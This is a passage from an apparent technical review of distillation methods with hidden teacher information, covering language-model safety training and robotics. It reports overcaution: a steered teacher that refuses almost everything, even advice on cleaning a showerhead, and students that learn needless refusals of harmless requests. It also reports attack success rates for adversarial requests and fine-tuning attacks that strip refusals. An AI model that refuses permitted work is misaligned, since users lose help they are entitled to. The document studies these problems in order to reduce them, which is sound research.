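| Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success | 31.5% | 19.3% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless requests answered | 94.4% | 85.2% | 81.6% | 88.8% |
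| Qwen2.5-14B | Attack success | 23.9% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmless requests answered | 96.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Attack success | 29.1% | 11.4% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmless requests answered | 94.8% | 71.2% | 67.2% | 87.6% |

PolicyAlign cut attack success by at least three-quarters in every model, but the share of harmless requests answered fell by 2 to 7 percentage points. It also damaged other abilities less than fine-tuning on safe answers did. On a mathematics test, the 7-billion-parameter model originally scored 53.4%, compared with 40.4% after fine-tuning on safe answers and 54.2% after PolicyAlign.

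Surprisingly, the students did better on both measures than the original model with the policy in its prompt, which was the teacher at the start of training. They did better on harmless requests because every training request violated the policy, so they never practised copying the teacher's needless refusals. The teacher becomes safer as it absorbs the student's weights, which may explain the better result on harmful requests, but Wu and colleagues did not test a fixed teacher for comparison.

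They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on professional codes for doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. The average harmfulness of its answers to unsafe requests, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.9 to 2.1 in law and from 4.3 to 2.2 in finance, so some harmful advice remained. The model still answered about 99% of harmless requests in both fields.

The cause of these gains is easier to identify than the reason models refuse less often after copying another model's outputs. Without the policy in the teacher's prompt, teacher and student would start with identical probabilities and the training loss would be zero. The initial push towards refusing must therefore come from the policy text, but that text can change how the teacher writes as well as what it decides.

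### Late corrections and irrelevant style

A teacher with a safety policy may be unable to correct an answer that is well under way. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having an untrained student begin answering harmful requests and a teacher, prompted to refuse, finish each answer. The share of answers that ended up safe, called the "teacher rescue rate", dropped sharply as the student's part grew longer. After several steps of a dangerous procedure, the most likely continuation may be the next step, even for a model instructed to refuse. The teacher's probabilities can then teach the student to carry on.

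DAgger has the same weakness when a teacher can't recover from a student's mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore limit the length of the student's answers during training so that the teacher still rescues at least 75% of them. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the limit started at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 after 50 steps. Attack success was 13.9% with this schedule, compared with 15.8% with a fixed limit of 128 tokens and 17.2% with a fixed limit of 1,024.

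They also found that about 8% of tokens accounted for more than 80% of the KL divergence. By their classification, over half of the divergence at those tokens was unrelated to safety and came from grammatical words, topic-specific vocabulary, and positions where teacher and student preferred the same token with different confidence. EOPSA therefore trains only on tokens where the teacher turns away from complying (for example, "But" where the student would write "The"), begins to consider risk, or names a risk (such as "illegal"). This leaves about seven tokens per answer, down from 654.

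| Model | Measure | Original | Distillation on all tokens | EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Attack success | 45.6% | 16.5% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmless requests refused | 0.2% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Attack success | 28.6% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmless requests refused | 1.2% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Attack success | 54.8% | 24.4% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Harmless requests refused | 1.4% | 5.4% | 14.6% |

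The last model is one of the R1 students with weak refusals described in the previous section. Distillation from a teacher with refusal instructions largely fixed this weakness, but the model then refused about one in seven harmless requests.

The discarded tokens carry more safety signal than their labels suggest. When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model only on grammatical words, attack success fell from 45.6% to 24.4%. The selected tokens, where the teacher began to consider risk, carry a stronger signal. Training only on them lowered attack success to 10.7%, even though answers averaged fewer than one such token each.

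### A teacher that refuses almost everything

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written policy with a change to the teacher's internal activations. It adds a refusal direction, estimated from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, to the activations at every token. The resulting teacher refuses nearly everything. When asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, it warned that doing so could harm the user's health and the environment.

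They chose this method because some models barely respond to a safety instruction, and a student can't learn a policy from a teacher that doesn't follow it. A short safety instruction in the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate only from 4.6% to 4.5%, while adding the refusal direction reduced it to zero.

The student trains on just 100 harmful requests, and the loss includes only 50 tokens that the refusal direction makes much more likely. The table shows each model's average attack success rate over seven tests and the share of 805 harmless requests it refused.

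| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, student | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, student | Harmless refused, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 100% |

The Qwen results are more informative than the Llama results. Attack success against Qwen2.5-7B fell by two-thirds, while its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 11 to 22 out of 805. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student hardly changed on either measure, so it may have refused few harmless requests because it learned little from its teacher. Li and colleagues measured these refusals on ordinary requests, so the results don't show how often the students refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

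One reason the students avoided their teacher's habit is that they trained only on harmful requests, as in PolicyAlign. The loss may also have held them back. At each position it is

Σ_v π_S(v) · log [ π_S(v) / π_T(v) ]

with the sum running over only the 50 selected tokens. A complete KL divergence is lowest when student and teacher agree. Here the remaining tokens can absorb any leftover probability, so each term can be minimised separately, and setting its derivative to zero gives

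π_S(v) = π_T(v) / e

The loss is therefore lowest when the student gives each selected token about 37% of the teacher's probability. If the teacher begins a refusal with "Sorry" 90% of the time, the student's target is 33%. One pass through 100 requests may not raise the student's probability even to 33%.

The choice of tokens matters. When Li and colleagues selected tokens from the ordinary Llama-3-8B's answers instead of the altered teacher's, most were formatting, such as line breaks. Training on those tokens raised attack success on one test from 1% to 75%.

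### When the hidden information differs for each request

PolicyAlign can work because its policy is the same in every training example, so training can remove any error caused by hiding the policy from the student. The student only has to learn which requests the rules cover. Information about an individual user or request is harder to pass on.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied requests in which an image and a question are harmless separately but may be dangerous together. Their teacher received a note about the user's likely intent, while the student had only the image and question.

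Notes from an existing dataset raised the share of the teacher's responses that opened with a refusal from 12.9% to 45.0%, and lowered the share that were both safe and helpful from 25.0% to 11.7%. Some notes included motives that neither the image nor the question supported. Others gave the most harmful interpretation when innocent explanations were plausible.

The researchers then used language models to write new notes in four steps, which described the visible evidence in the image, described the text, combined the two, and checked the result. The notes recorded open questions and innocent interpretations, and left out safety labels and instructions to refuse. With these notes, 41.7% of the teacher's responses were both safe and helpful, and 12.1% opened with a refusal. All the reported success rates are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests they come from only 60 of the 300 test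 inputs.

Deng and colleagues trained a student from each version of the teacher. The table gives the share of each student's responses that were both safe and helpful on five groups of tests.

| Teacher's notes | SIUO and HoliSafe | BeaverTails-V | MSSBench | MOSSBench | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.9% | 31.0% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| None | 46.1% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 30.0% | 26.1% |
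| Existing notes | 41.7% | 35.5% | 38.0% | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| New notes, assigned to the wrong inputs | 43.6% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| New notes | 53.5% | 49.0% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 34.1% |

The existing notes were most harmful on MM-SafetyBench and on MOSSBench, which tests whether a model is too cautious about harmless requests. The student had learned its teacher's unjustified caution as if it were a safety boundary. The new notes helped only when they matched the input, so the improvement didn't come simply from giving the teacher more text about safety.

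These notes interpret evidence that the student also has. If a note instead recorded what the user actually planned to do, two people could send the same image and question with different plans, and the student would have to average the teacher's responses, as with the clinician's note in the drug-dose example. The new notes avoid this by leaving the uncertainty in place. The teacher can then give advice that depends, for instance, on whether the user has permission, and the student can copy it without knowing whether they do.

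### Testing the reconstruction criterion

Robert and Qader take from robotics the criterion that privileged information is harmless if the student can reconstruct it and harmful if the student has to memorise it. Some evidence from language models supports this criterion. They cite a comparison by Yu and colleagues in which a weaker student learned from a stronger teacher. The student scored 63.0 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, when the teacher had no privileged information. It scored 59.5 when the teacher had the final answers, which the student could not reconstruct, and 71.3 when the teacher had step-by-step hints.

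Safety policies don't fit the criterion as worded. A student can't work out NIST's guidance from a question about explosives, so it has to memorise what the guidance requires. PolicyAlign's students did this and still became safer. Memorising is harmful when the hidden information changes from one example to the next, because the student then applies what it learned from one case to another. The criterion would be more accurate if it required the student to be able to predict the teacher's response from its own input and anything that stays constant throughout training and use.

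The intent study shows that reconstruction isn't sufficient either. A student can reproduce an overly suspicious reading of an image from the image itself, so it can learn the habit and apply it widely. It couldn't reconstruct notes assigned to the wrong inputs, but those notes did less harm. Averaged over the five groups, the student trained with the mismatched notes scored 36.5%, slightly above the untrained model's 34.7%, while the student trained with the existing notes scored 28.2%. The reconstruction criterion helps predict whether a student can copy its teacher, but developers also have to check whether the teacher's behaviour is worth copying.

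### Over-refusal

Most of these methods made students refuse more harmless requests. Fu, Yu and colleagues try to prevent this in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) by varying the teacher's prompt. Harmful requests come with a prompt that encourages refusal, and harmless ones come with a prompt that encourages helpfulness. The teacher can therefore tell from its prompt which kind of request it has received, but the student has to infer this from the request's wording, so it may learn a mixture of answering and refusing for borderline requests.

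The evidence on this method is mixed. Fu and colleagues searched for prompts that strongly changed the teacher's behaviour, and found that prompts with stronger effects produced safer students without increasing over-refusal. But when Liu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-1.7B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.2% to 10.6%, more than with ordinary self-distillation or EOPSA.

A long policy can also make a teacher terse. Wen, Liu and colleagues report in *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) that a teacher with a safety constitution in its prompt wrote short, cautious responses with much less variety. They attribute the student's loss of expressiveness to this change, so they recalibrate the teacher by fine-tuning it before distillation. The mathematics teachers that were given worked solutions had a similar problem.

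### Requests unlike the training examples

Wu and colleagues trained the students on requests a language model wrote from the policy, then tested them on requests from other sources, including many disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The large drop in attack success shows that what the students learned carried over to these requests. But the 7-billion-parameter student still answered 15.4% of the adversarial requests in Fortress, a test about national security and public safety. Each test used a single text message, so the results don't cover long conversations or images.

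Formatting can matter as much as wording. Guo, Ma and colleagues (*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, 2026) used the original safe model as a teacher to repair models that an attacker had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. This teacher had no hidden policy, but the results show that distilled refusals can closely reproduce a teacher's weaknesses. The original Llama-2 model answered 1.7% of harmful requests in its usual chat format and 18.6% in a minimal one. After an attack that used the minimal format, students repaired in the chat format answered 2.1%, and those repaired in the minimal format answered 20.1%. When the attack used the chat format and the repair used the minimal one, the rate was 28.3%. A developer who tested only in chat format would miss most of these failures.

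None of these experiments shows whether students learn a policy's general principles or only how to handle the kinds of request they were trained on. Researchers could test this by giving the teacher a policy with ten rules, leaving out all training requests that concern one rule, and then checking whether the student follows that rule. An early result by Askell and colleagues suggests that some generalisation is possible, since their example conversations improved behaviour that the conversations didn't demonstrate, but the model had those examples in its prompt.

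### Policies that change after training

A developer can edit a policy in a prompt immediately, but a student that has learned the old version needs more training. That training may take little compute. PolicyAlign took about 10 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and 16 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Wu and colleagues leave handling different versions of a policy and conflicts between overlapping rules to future work.

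Adding a prohibition should be easier than removing one, because PolicyAlign generates only requests that violate the current policy. If a new version permits questions about a medicine that the old version prohibited, the method will produce no training examples of those questions, and the student may go on refusing them. The developer would have to add requests that the old policy prohibited and the new one allows. Even then, the teacher may refuse them too, because it would start from a model that had already learned the old refusals, and the new policy in its prompt would have to override them.

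## Training methods that account for what the student cannot see

A student can learn a fixed rulebook that only its teacher has, but ordinary distillation fails when the hidden facts change from case to case and affect what the teacher does. Developers can change the teacher, change when or how closely the student copies it, or use the hidden information only to judge the student's own actions.

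### Changing the teacher

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote their driving teacher by hand so that it slowed down where the student's view was poor. Other researchers have tried to make the teacher learn such adjustments.

#### A2D

A2D (adaptive asymmetric DAgger) is the method that taught the car of Warrington and colleagues to avoid the child behind the truck. It trains teacher and student together by repeating three steps:

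1. **Collect data.** Let the student act, with the teacher taking some of the decisions early in training, and record the states, observations, actions and rewards.
2. **Refine the teacher.** Adjust the teacher to raise the reward that a student imitating it would earn.
3. **Refit the student.** Train the student to imitate the revised teacher, as in DAgger.

When the student takes all the decisions, the second step moves the teacher's parameters in the direction

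average of [ π_T(a | s) / π_S(a | o) ] · Q(a, o) · ∇ log π_T(a | s)

The ratio corrects for the student having chosen the recorded actions. Q(a, o) is the expected total reward after action a, given only what the student has observed.

Q depends on the observation o and not on the state s, so the teacher gets credit for actions that would work for a student without its information. On the frozen lake, crossing benefits the teacher, but not a student that can't locate the weak ice. The update therefore pushes the teacher to walk around the lake even when it knows a safe route across, and the student can copy this behavior.

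Warrington and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, this procedure converges to the best policy available to the student if two conditions hold. Some teacher's actions must average to that policy, and the student's network must be able to represent any such average. The first condition may fail when the student needs to remember something the state doesn't record, such as which rooms it has already searched.

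A2D reached the best possible rewards for the student, 4 in Frozen Lake and 2 in Tiger Door. It needed about as much simulated experience as reinforcement learning with the full state.

The practical version of A2D estimates Q partly from the rewards in recorded runs, which can bring the hidden information back into the estimate. Each run has one true state, so an action that succeeded only because of that state looks good in general. In a smaller Tiger Door, with the goal one step away, the teacher learned to walk straight to the goal and earned 18. Its student scored −42, the average of 18 for the goal and −102 for the tiger. Training a separate network to estimate Q solved the problem.

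When training relied too heavily on recorded rewards in Frozen Lake, the student found the safe route, but its chance of stepping onto the weak ice sometimes rose slightly after much more training. Developers using A2D should therefore keep testing for the hazard after the reward has levelled off, and save earlier versions of the student.

#### Penalising actions the student can't match

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward wherever the student would act differently:

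adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ · KL(π_T ‖ π_S)

A penalty discourages the teacher from entering situations where the student can't imitate it. A second term in the training loss pulls the teacher's actions towards the student's. Rendering camera images at every step would be slow, so an additional network estimates the student's actions from the teacher's inputs, and the simulator renders images for only some of the steps.

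The researchers first tested the method in a maze where the teacher could tell a safe path from lava and the student could not. The teacher learned to walk around the maze, and the student followed it to the goal in every test.

They also trained a simulated quadrotor to fly among four pillars. The ordinary teacher had each pillar's relative position, so it did not need to point the camera where it was going. The adjusted teacher turned the camera towards its direction of travel. Its student succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 8% for DAgger and 5% for behaviour cloning.

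Much of this gain came from having the teacher and student share the final layer of their networks, which gave 38% without any adjustment to the teacher. The remaining eight points could be due to chance, since the researchers trained each version only three times and the results varied. Adjusting the teacher had a clearer benefit when a robot arm had to open a drawer. Success rose from 61% to 88% as the teacher learned to keep the arm from blocking the camera's view of the handle.

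The penalty measures how much the teacher and student disagree, regardless of how dangerous the disagreement is. In the version of the lake where the ice ahead is weak one time in a thousand, the average KL divergence at that square is about 0.008, while walking round reduces the teacher's reward by 8 points. With λ at 1, the teacher would still cross. Raising the penalty for falling through the ice wouldn't help either, because the teacher collects the training runs and never falls. A2D avoids this problem because it takes the student's own falls into account.

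#### Restricting the teacher to shared features

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) prevents the teacher from using information that the student can't recover. Two encoder networks convert the teacher's and the student's observations into the same kind of feature list. Training rewards the encoders for matching each teacher observation with the student observation from the same moment, out of a batch of several hundred. A fact that appears only in the teacher's observation doesn't help with this matching, so the encoders tend to leave it out of the features.

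Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the teacher's features. In deployment, the same policy runs on the student's features, so the student has no separate imitation stage. Two more losses keep the paired features close together and limit how much changes in the encoders disturb the policy.

The reward must not influence the encoders. When the researchers allowed this in Corners, a game with a goal hidden in one of four corners, the teacher still succeeded every time, but the student's success rate fell from 100% to 28%. The encoders had presumably started to pass on the goal's location. Without that influence, a classifier predicted the goal's location from the teacher's features at the start of a run with 25.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

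The table gives the student's success rate in three simulated tasks.

| Task | What the student lacks | DAgger | Student-informed teacher | Reinforcement learning from observations | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | The goal's location | 38% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | Obstacles beside and behind it | 15% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | Positions of boxes out of view | 84% | 49% | 78% | 98% |

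Plain reinforcement learning also solved the two simpler tasks, so RAIL's advantage appeared only when the student had to learn from images. In a fourth task, which involved running with half of the image hidden, RAIL's student scored 2,510 and plain reinforcement learning scored 1,824. Training took about four hours with RAIL and seven with plain reinforcement learning.

Mammadov and colleagues also retested the older methods with students that had the hidden information. All of these students matched or came close to their teachers, which confirms that missing information had caused most of the failures.

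In TunnelVision, hitting an obstacle ends the run in failure, so a 100% success rate means the student avoided collisions in those tests. The researchers didn't report collisions separately, and they don't guarantee that the features exclude everything the student can't recover. The method also requires a simulator that records what the teacher and student would each observe at the same moment.

A teacher restricted in this way can still learn caution, because its reward still depends on hazards that the features leave out. For example, a driving teacher could learn to slow down beside a parked truck.

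#### Training the teacher with extra noise

Song and colleagues found a simpler adjustment that doesn't involve the student. They trained teachers for two simulated walking tasks with random errors added to the motor commands, using standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.5. They then used DAgger to distill each teacher in an environment where the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2.

Some teachers trained with noise above 0.2 produced students that earned higher rewards than the student of the teacher trained at 0.2. The gain was substantial for a humanoid robot and modest for a dog-like one. These teachers' actions were also easier for the students to predict.

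A likely reason is that a teacher whose motors often misfire can't rely on precise movements, so it learns to act similarly in similar states. The student then loses less when it confuses two such states. The benefit disappeared when the environment had no motor noise.

Song and colleagues measured only reward. A noisy teacher might leave more room around obstacles, which would also make the student safer, but noise does not train a teacher to prepare for a hazard it can always detect. The teacher would still step around the weak ice, perhaps by a wider margin, and its student would still lack the information to do the same.

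### Changing when the student imitates

Some developers can't retrain the teacher, for example because it is a route-finding program. ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, leaves the teacher unchanged and reduces its influence where the student can't follow it. For each situation, the loss is

w · imitation loss + (1 − w) · reward loss

where the reward loss comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. The weight w depends on an auxiliary imitator, a second output of the student's network that trains only by copying the teacher:

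w = exp( −α · KL(π_T ‖ π_aux) )

The weight w is close to 1 when the auxiliary imitator can predict the teacher's action, so the student imitates, and close to 0 when it can't, so the student learns from reward. For a teacher that always chooses a single action, w is p^α, where p is the probability the auxiliary imitator gives that action. In Poisoned Doors with four doors, the teacher opens one of three and the imitator can only guess which, so p is 1/3. With α = 4, w is 1/81, and the student learns almost entirely from reward.

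ADVISOR scored 1 in that game, the most a student can earn without the hidden information. The best fixed or sequential combination of imitation and reinforcement learning scored −0.17. In a game about crossing rivers of lava, ADVISOR scored 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for imitation alone. When the teacher gave random advice near the goal, ADVISOR still scored 0.94, but imitation scored 0.02.

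The results were more mixed in realistic simulated buildings. When the task was to reach a given position, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time and reinforcement learning alone 79.0%. When the task was to find a type of object, ADVISOR succeeded 29.9% of the time and reinforcement learning 31.6%. Weihs and colleagues measured rewards and success rates but did not count hazards separately.

This weighting handles rare hazards poorly. If the ice ahead is weak one time in a thousand, the auxiliary imitator correctly predicts that the teacher will go straight in the other 999 cases. With α at 4, w is then 0.996, so the student mostly copies the crossing. It learns from reward only in the one dangerous case, and the penalty there would have to outweigh all the imitation. Weihs and colleagues mention an alternative that uses the largest disagreement among situations that look the same to the student.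 That would lower w for every crossing, but the developer would need to know which situations look the same.

#### Partial copying in language models

For language models, Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, limits how much of the teacher's hidden information the student copies. This method, anchored residual guidance, has no reward term. It runs the teacher twice on the student's text, once with the full worked solution in the prompt and once with only the first half of the reasoning and no final answer. The student's target is then

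log q(v) = log q_part(v) + λ · [ log q_full(v) − log q_part(v) ] − C

where v is a candidate token, q_part and q_full are the teacher's probabilities with the partial and full solutions, and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ at 0 the student copies the partly informed teacher, and with λ at 1 it copies the fully informed one.

For example, suppose the model must either answer immediately or continue reasoning. The partly informed teacher gives the immediate answer a 1% probability, and the fully informed teacher gives it 60%. With λ at 0.6, the target is about 17%.

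A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 70.3% on seven tests of mathematics, programming, science and medicine, compared with 67.9% using the fully informed teacher and 65.2% using the partly informed one. The 70.3% average may overstate the method's performance, because its two mathematics scores match the best results from different values of λ. These were 74.6% on MATH500 with λ = 0.8 and 57.5% on AMC 2023 with λ = 0.6, and neither setting gave both.

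Zhang also counted "shortcuts", in which the student's text relied on information it didn't have, such as a reference solution missing from its prompt. Over 21 checkpoints during training, the average count was 7.5, compared with 13.0 for the student of the fully informed teacher. By the end of training, the two counts were closer, at 18 and 23.

Scoring each attempt with two versions of the teacher requires more computation. Zhang did not test refusals, and the method wouldn't transfer directly to a written safety policy, because cutting a policy in half would remove some of its rules. The method might suit a note about the user, with the partial version of the note containing only what the student could infer from the conversation.

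### Using hidden information to judge actions

The asymmetric actor-critic, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017 for robots that learn from images, trains two networks instead of having a student copy a teacher. The actor chooses actions using only the student's observations, and the critic uses the full state to estimate how much reward will follow. The developer discards the critic after training. Hu and colleagues' method for teaching robots to search divides the information in the same way.

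Each update moves the actor in the direction

average of A(s, a) · ∇ log π_S(a | o)

where A(s, a) is the critic's estimate of how much better action a is than the student's usual behaviour in state s. Several states may look the same to the student, so the updates combine into

Σ_s P(s | o) · A(s, a)

This also averages over the states the student can't tell apart, but it averages the results of each action instead of the teacher's choices. On the frozen lake, the losses from falling through outweigh the gains from crossing, so the updates favour walking round. In Tiger Door, pressing the button can earn credit for what it lets the student do next.

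The student must still discover these actions for itself. In the tests by Warrington and colleagues, the asymmetric actor-critic failed to find a good policy in either game within the training budget. Song and colleagues consider such methods necessary for tasks that require gathering information, but more resource-intensive than distillation.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it changes | Example result | Main cost | Safety measure |
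|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | The teacher learns what earns reward for its student | Best possible student reward in Frozen Lake and Tiger Door | Joint training, and careful estimation of Q | Collisions in one driving scenario |
| Student-informed teacher | The teacher pays a penalty for actions the student can't match | 46% success in quadrotor flight, compared with 8% for DAgger | Joint training, and a possibly weaker teacher | Success only |
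| RAIL | The teacher acts only on shared features | 98% success in CollectHealth, compared with 84% for DAgger | Paired observations for every step | Success only, though collisions count as failures in two tasks |
| Noise-trained teacher | The teacher practises with unreliable motors | Higher student reward in two walking tasks | Extra teacher training, and a search for the right noise level | None |
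| ADVISOR | The student imitates only where it can predict the teacher | 1 in Poisoned Doors, compared with −0.59 for imitation | Reinforcement learning for the student | Reward and success only |
| Anchored residual guidance | The student copies part of the effect of the hidden solution | 70.3% average accuracy, compared with 67.9% | Two teacher passes | None, though it counts shortcuts |
| Asymmetric actor-critic | Only the critic receives the hidden information | No good policy in Frozen Lake or Tiger Door within the budget | Slow exploration by the student | None in these tests |

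The methods were tested on different tasks, so their results can't be used to rank them. Only A2D was tested directly for the safety failure it was designed to prevent, and that test used a single simulated scenario.

### What the student's safety costs

Limiting a teacher to what its student can follow may make the teacher worse at the task. In the running task used by Mammadov and colleagues, an ordinary teacher scored 2,187 and a student-informed teacher scored 963. When the student had a complete view, the student-informed teacher scored only 1,865, so the method lowered the score somewhat even with nothing important hidden. RAIL's teacher scored 2,628, but the ordinary teacher had trained with a lower learning rate because its training was unstable, so the comparison isn't exact.

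A weaker teacher can be acceptable, since only the student is deployed. In A2D's frozen lake task, the teacher gives up more than half of its reward by walking around the lake, which is the route its student needs to learn. A weaker teacher becomes a problem when it gives up a behavior that the student could have learned. A penalty for disagreement between teacher and student can cause this early in training, when the student predicts most of the teacher's actions badly because it has had little practice.

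Methods that learn from reward also depend on the developer's choice of penalty. In Frozen Lake, the weak patch lies on the direct route a third of the time. If H is the penalty for falling through, crossing earns more than walking round when

(2/3) · 12 − (1/3) · (4 + H) > 4

which means whenever H is below 8. With a penalty of 5 instead of 100, every method that maximises reward would correctly teach the student to cross. If the patch were on the route only one time in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed about 8,000 before walking round became worthwhile.

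Rare hazards are also hard to learn about. In 10,000 training runs, a one-in-a-thousand hazard appears about ten times. A developer can make it appear more often, but the student will then learn more caution than the real risk warrants, and may go too slowly or refuse too much.

The student can't learn to avoid a hazard that the simulator leaves out. None of these methods would have protected the batteries of Solo-12, the parkour robot, because its simulation had no battery limit. Similarly, a language model's training prompts must include the dangerous requests, and the grader must recognise harmful answers.

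### Choosing a method

A developer can choose between these methods by asking up to three questions about each hazard, and the answers may differ within one system. For example, a car can estimate a lorry's speed from a few images and edge forward to see round a corner, but it may have no way to find out whether a child is standing behind a parked truck.

1. **Can the student infer the information?** Train a model to predict the teacher's action from the student's recent observations, and test it in situations that the student reaches. Check the dangerous cases separately, because a low average error can hide them. If the predictions are good there too, ordinary on-policy distillation should be enough. If they are slightly wrong, a longer history, better sensors or a noise-trained teacher may help. A fixed safety policy also belongs here, since the student can learn what it requires without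 reading it.

2. **Can the student obtain the information by acting?** It might press a button, turn a camera or ask the user a question. A fully informed teacher won't demonstrate these actions, so the student needs a reward that makes them worthwhile, as LEAP provides for zooming in on images. The asymmetric actor-critic, ADVISOR and A2D can all learn such actions, provided that training includes some attempts at them. The developer should also test what the student does when looking fails, because LEAP's student still answered too many questions when the evidence was missing.

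3. **Must the student be cautious without the information?** The developer then needs a teacher that takes the precaution whether or not the danger is present. If a simulator and a suitable reward are available, A2D or RAIL can train one. Otherwise, the developer can write the precaution into the teacher, as Nguyen and colleagues did for driving, or add a margin for uncertainty, as Yoo and colleagues did for their camera-based safety filter.

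Warrington and colleagues also suggest trying imitation first when a good teacher already exists, but warn that it may fail catastrophically. If there is no reliable teacher and the student's observations are small, such as a short list of numbers, they expect direct reinforcement learning to work well. They recommend A2D when the student has to learn from images and a compact description of the full state is available during training.

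Whichever method the developer chooses, the final test should place the hazard where the student can't detect it and count the failures. For a student model that drives a car, testers can have it approach parked trucks many times, with and without a child hidden behind them, and record the car's speed before the child could be visible. If the student still approaches too fast, a separate monitor can limit its speed.
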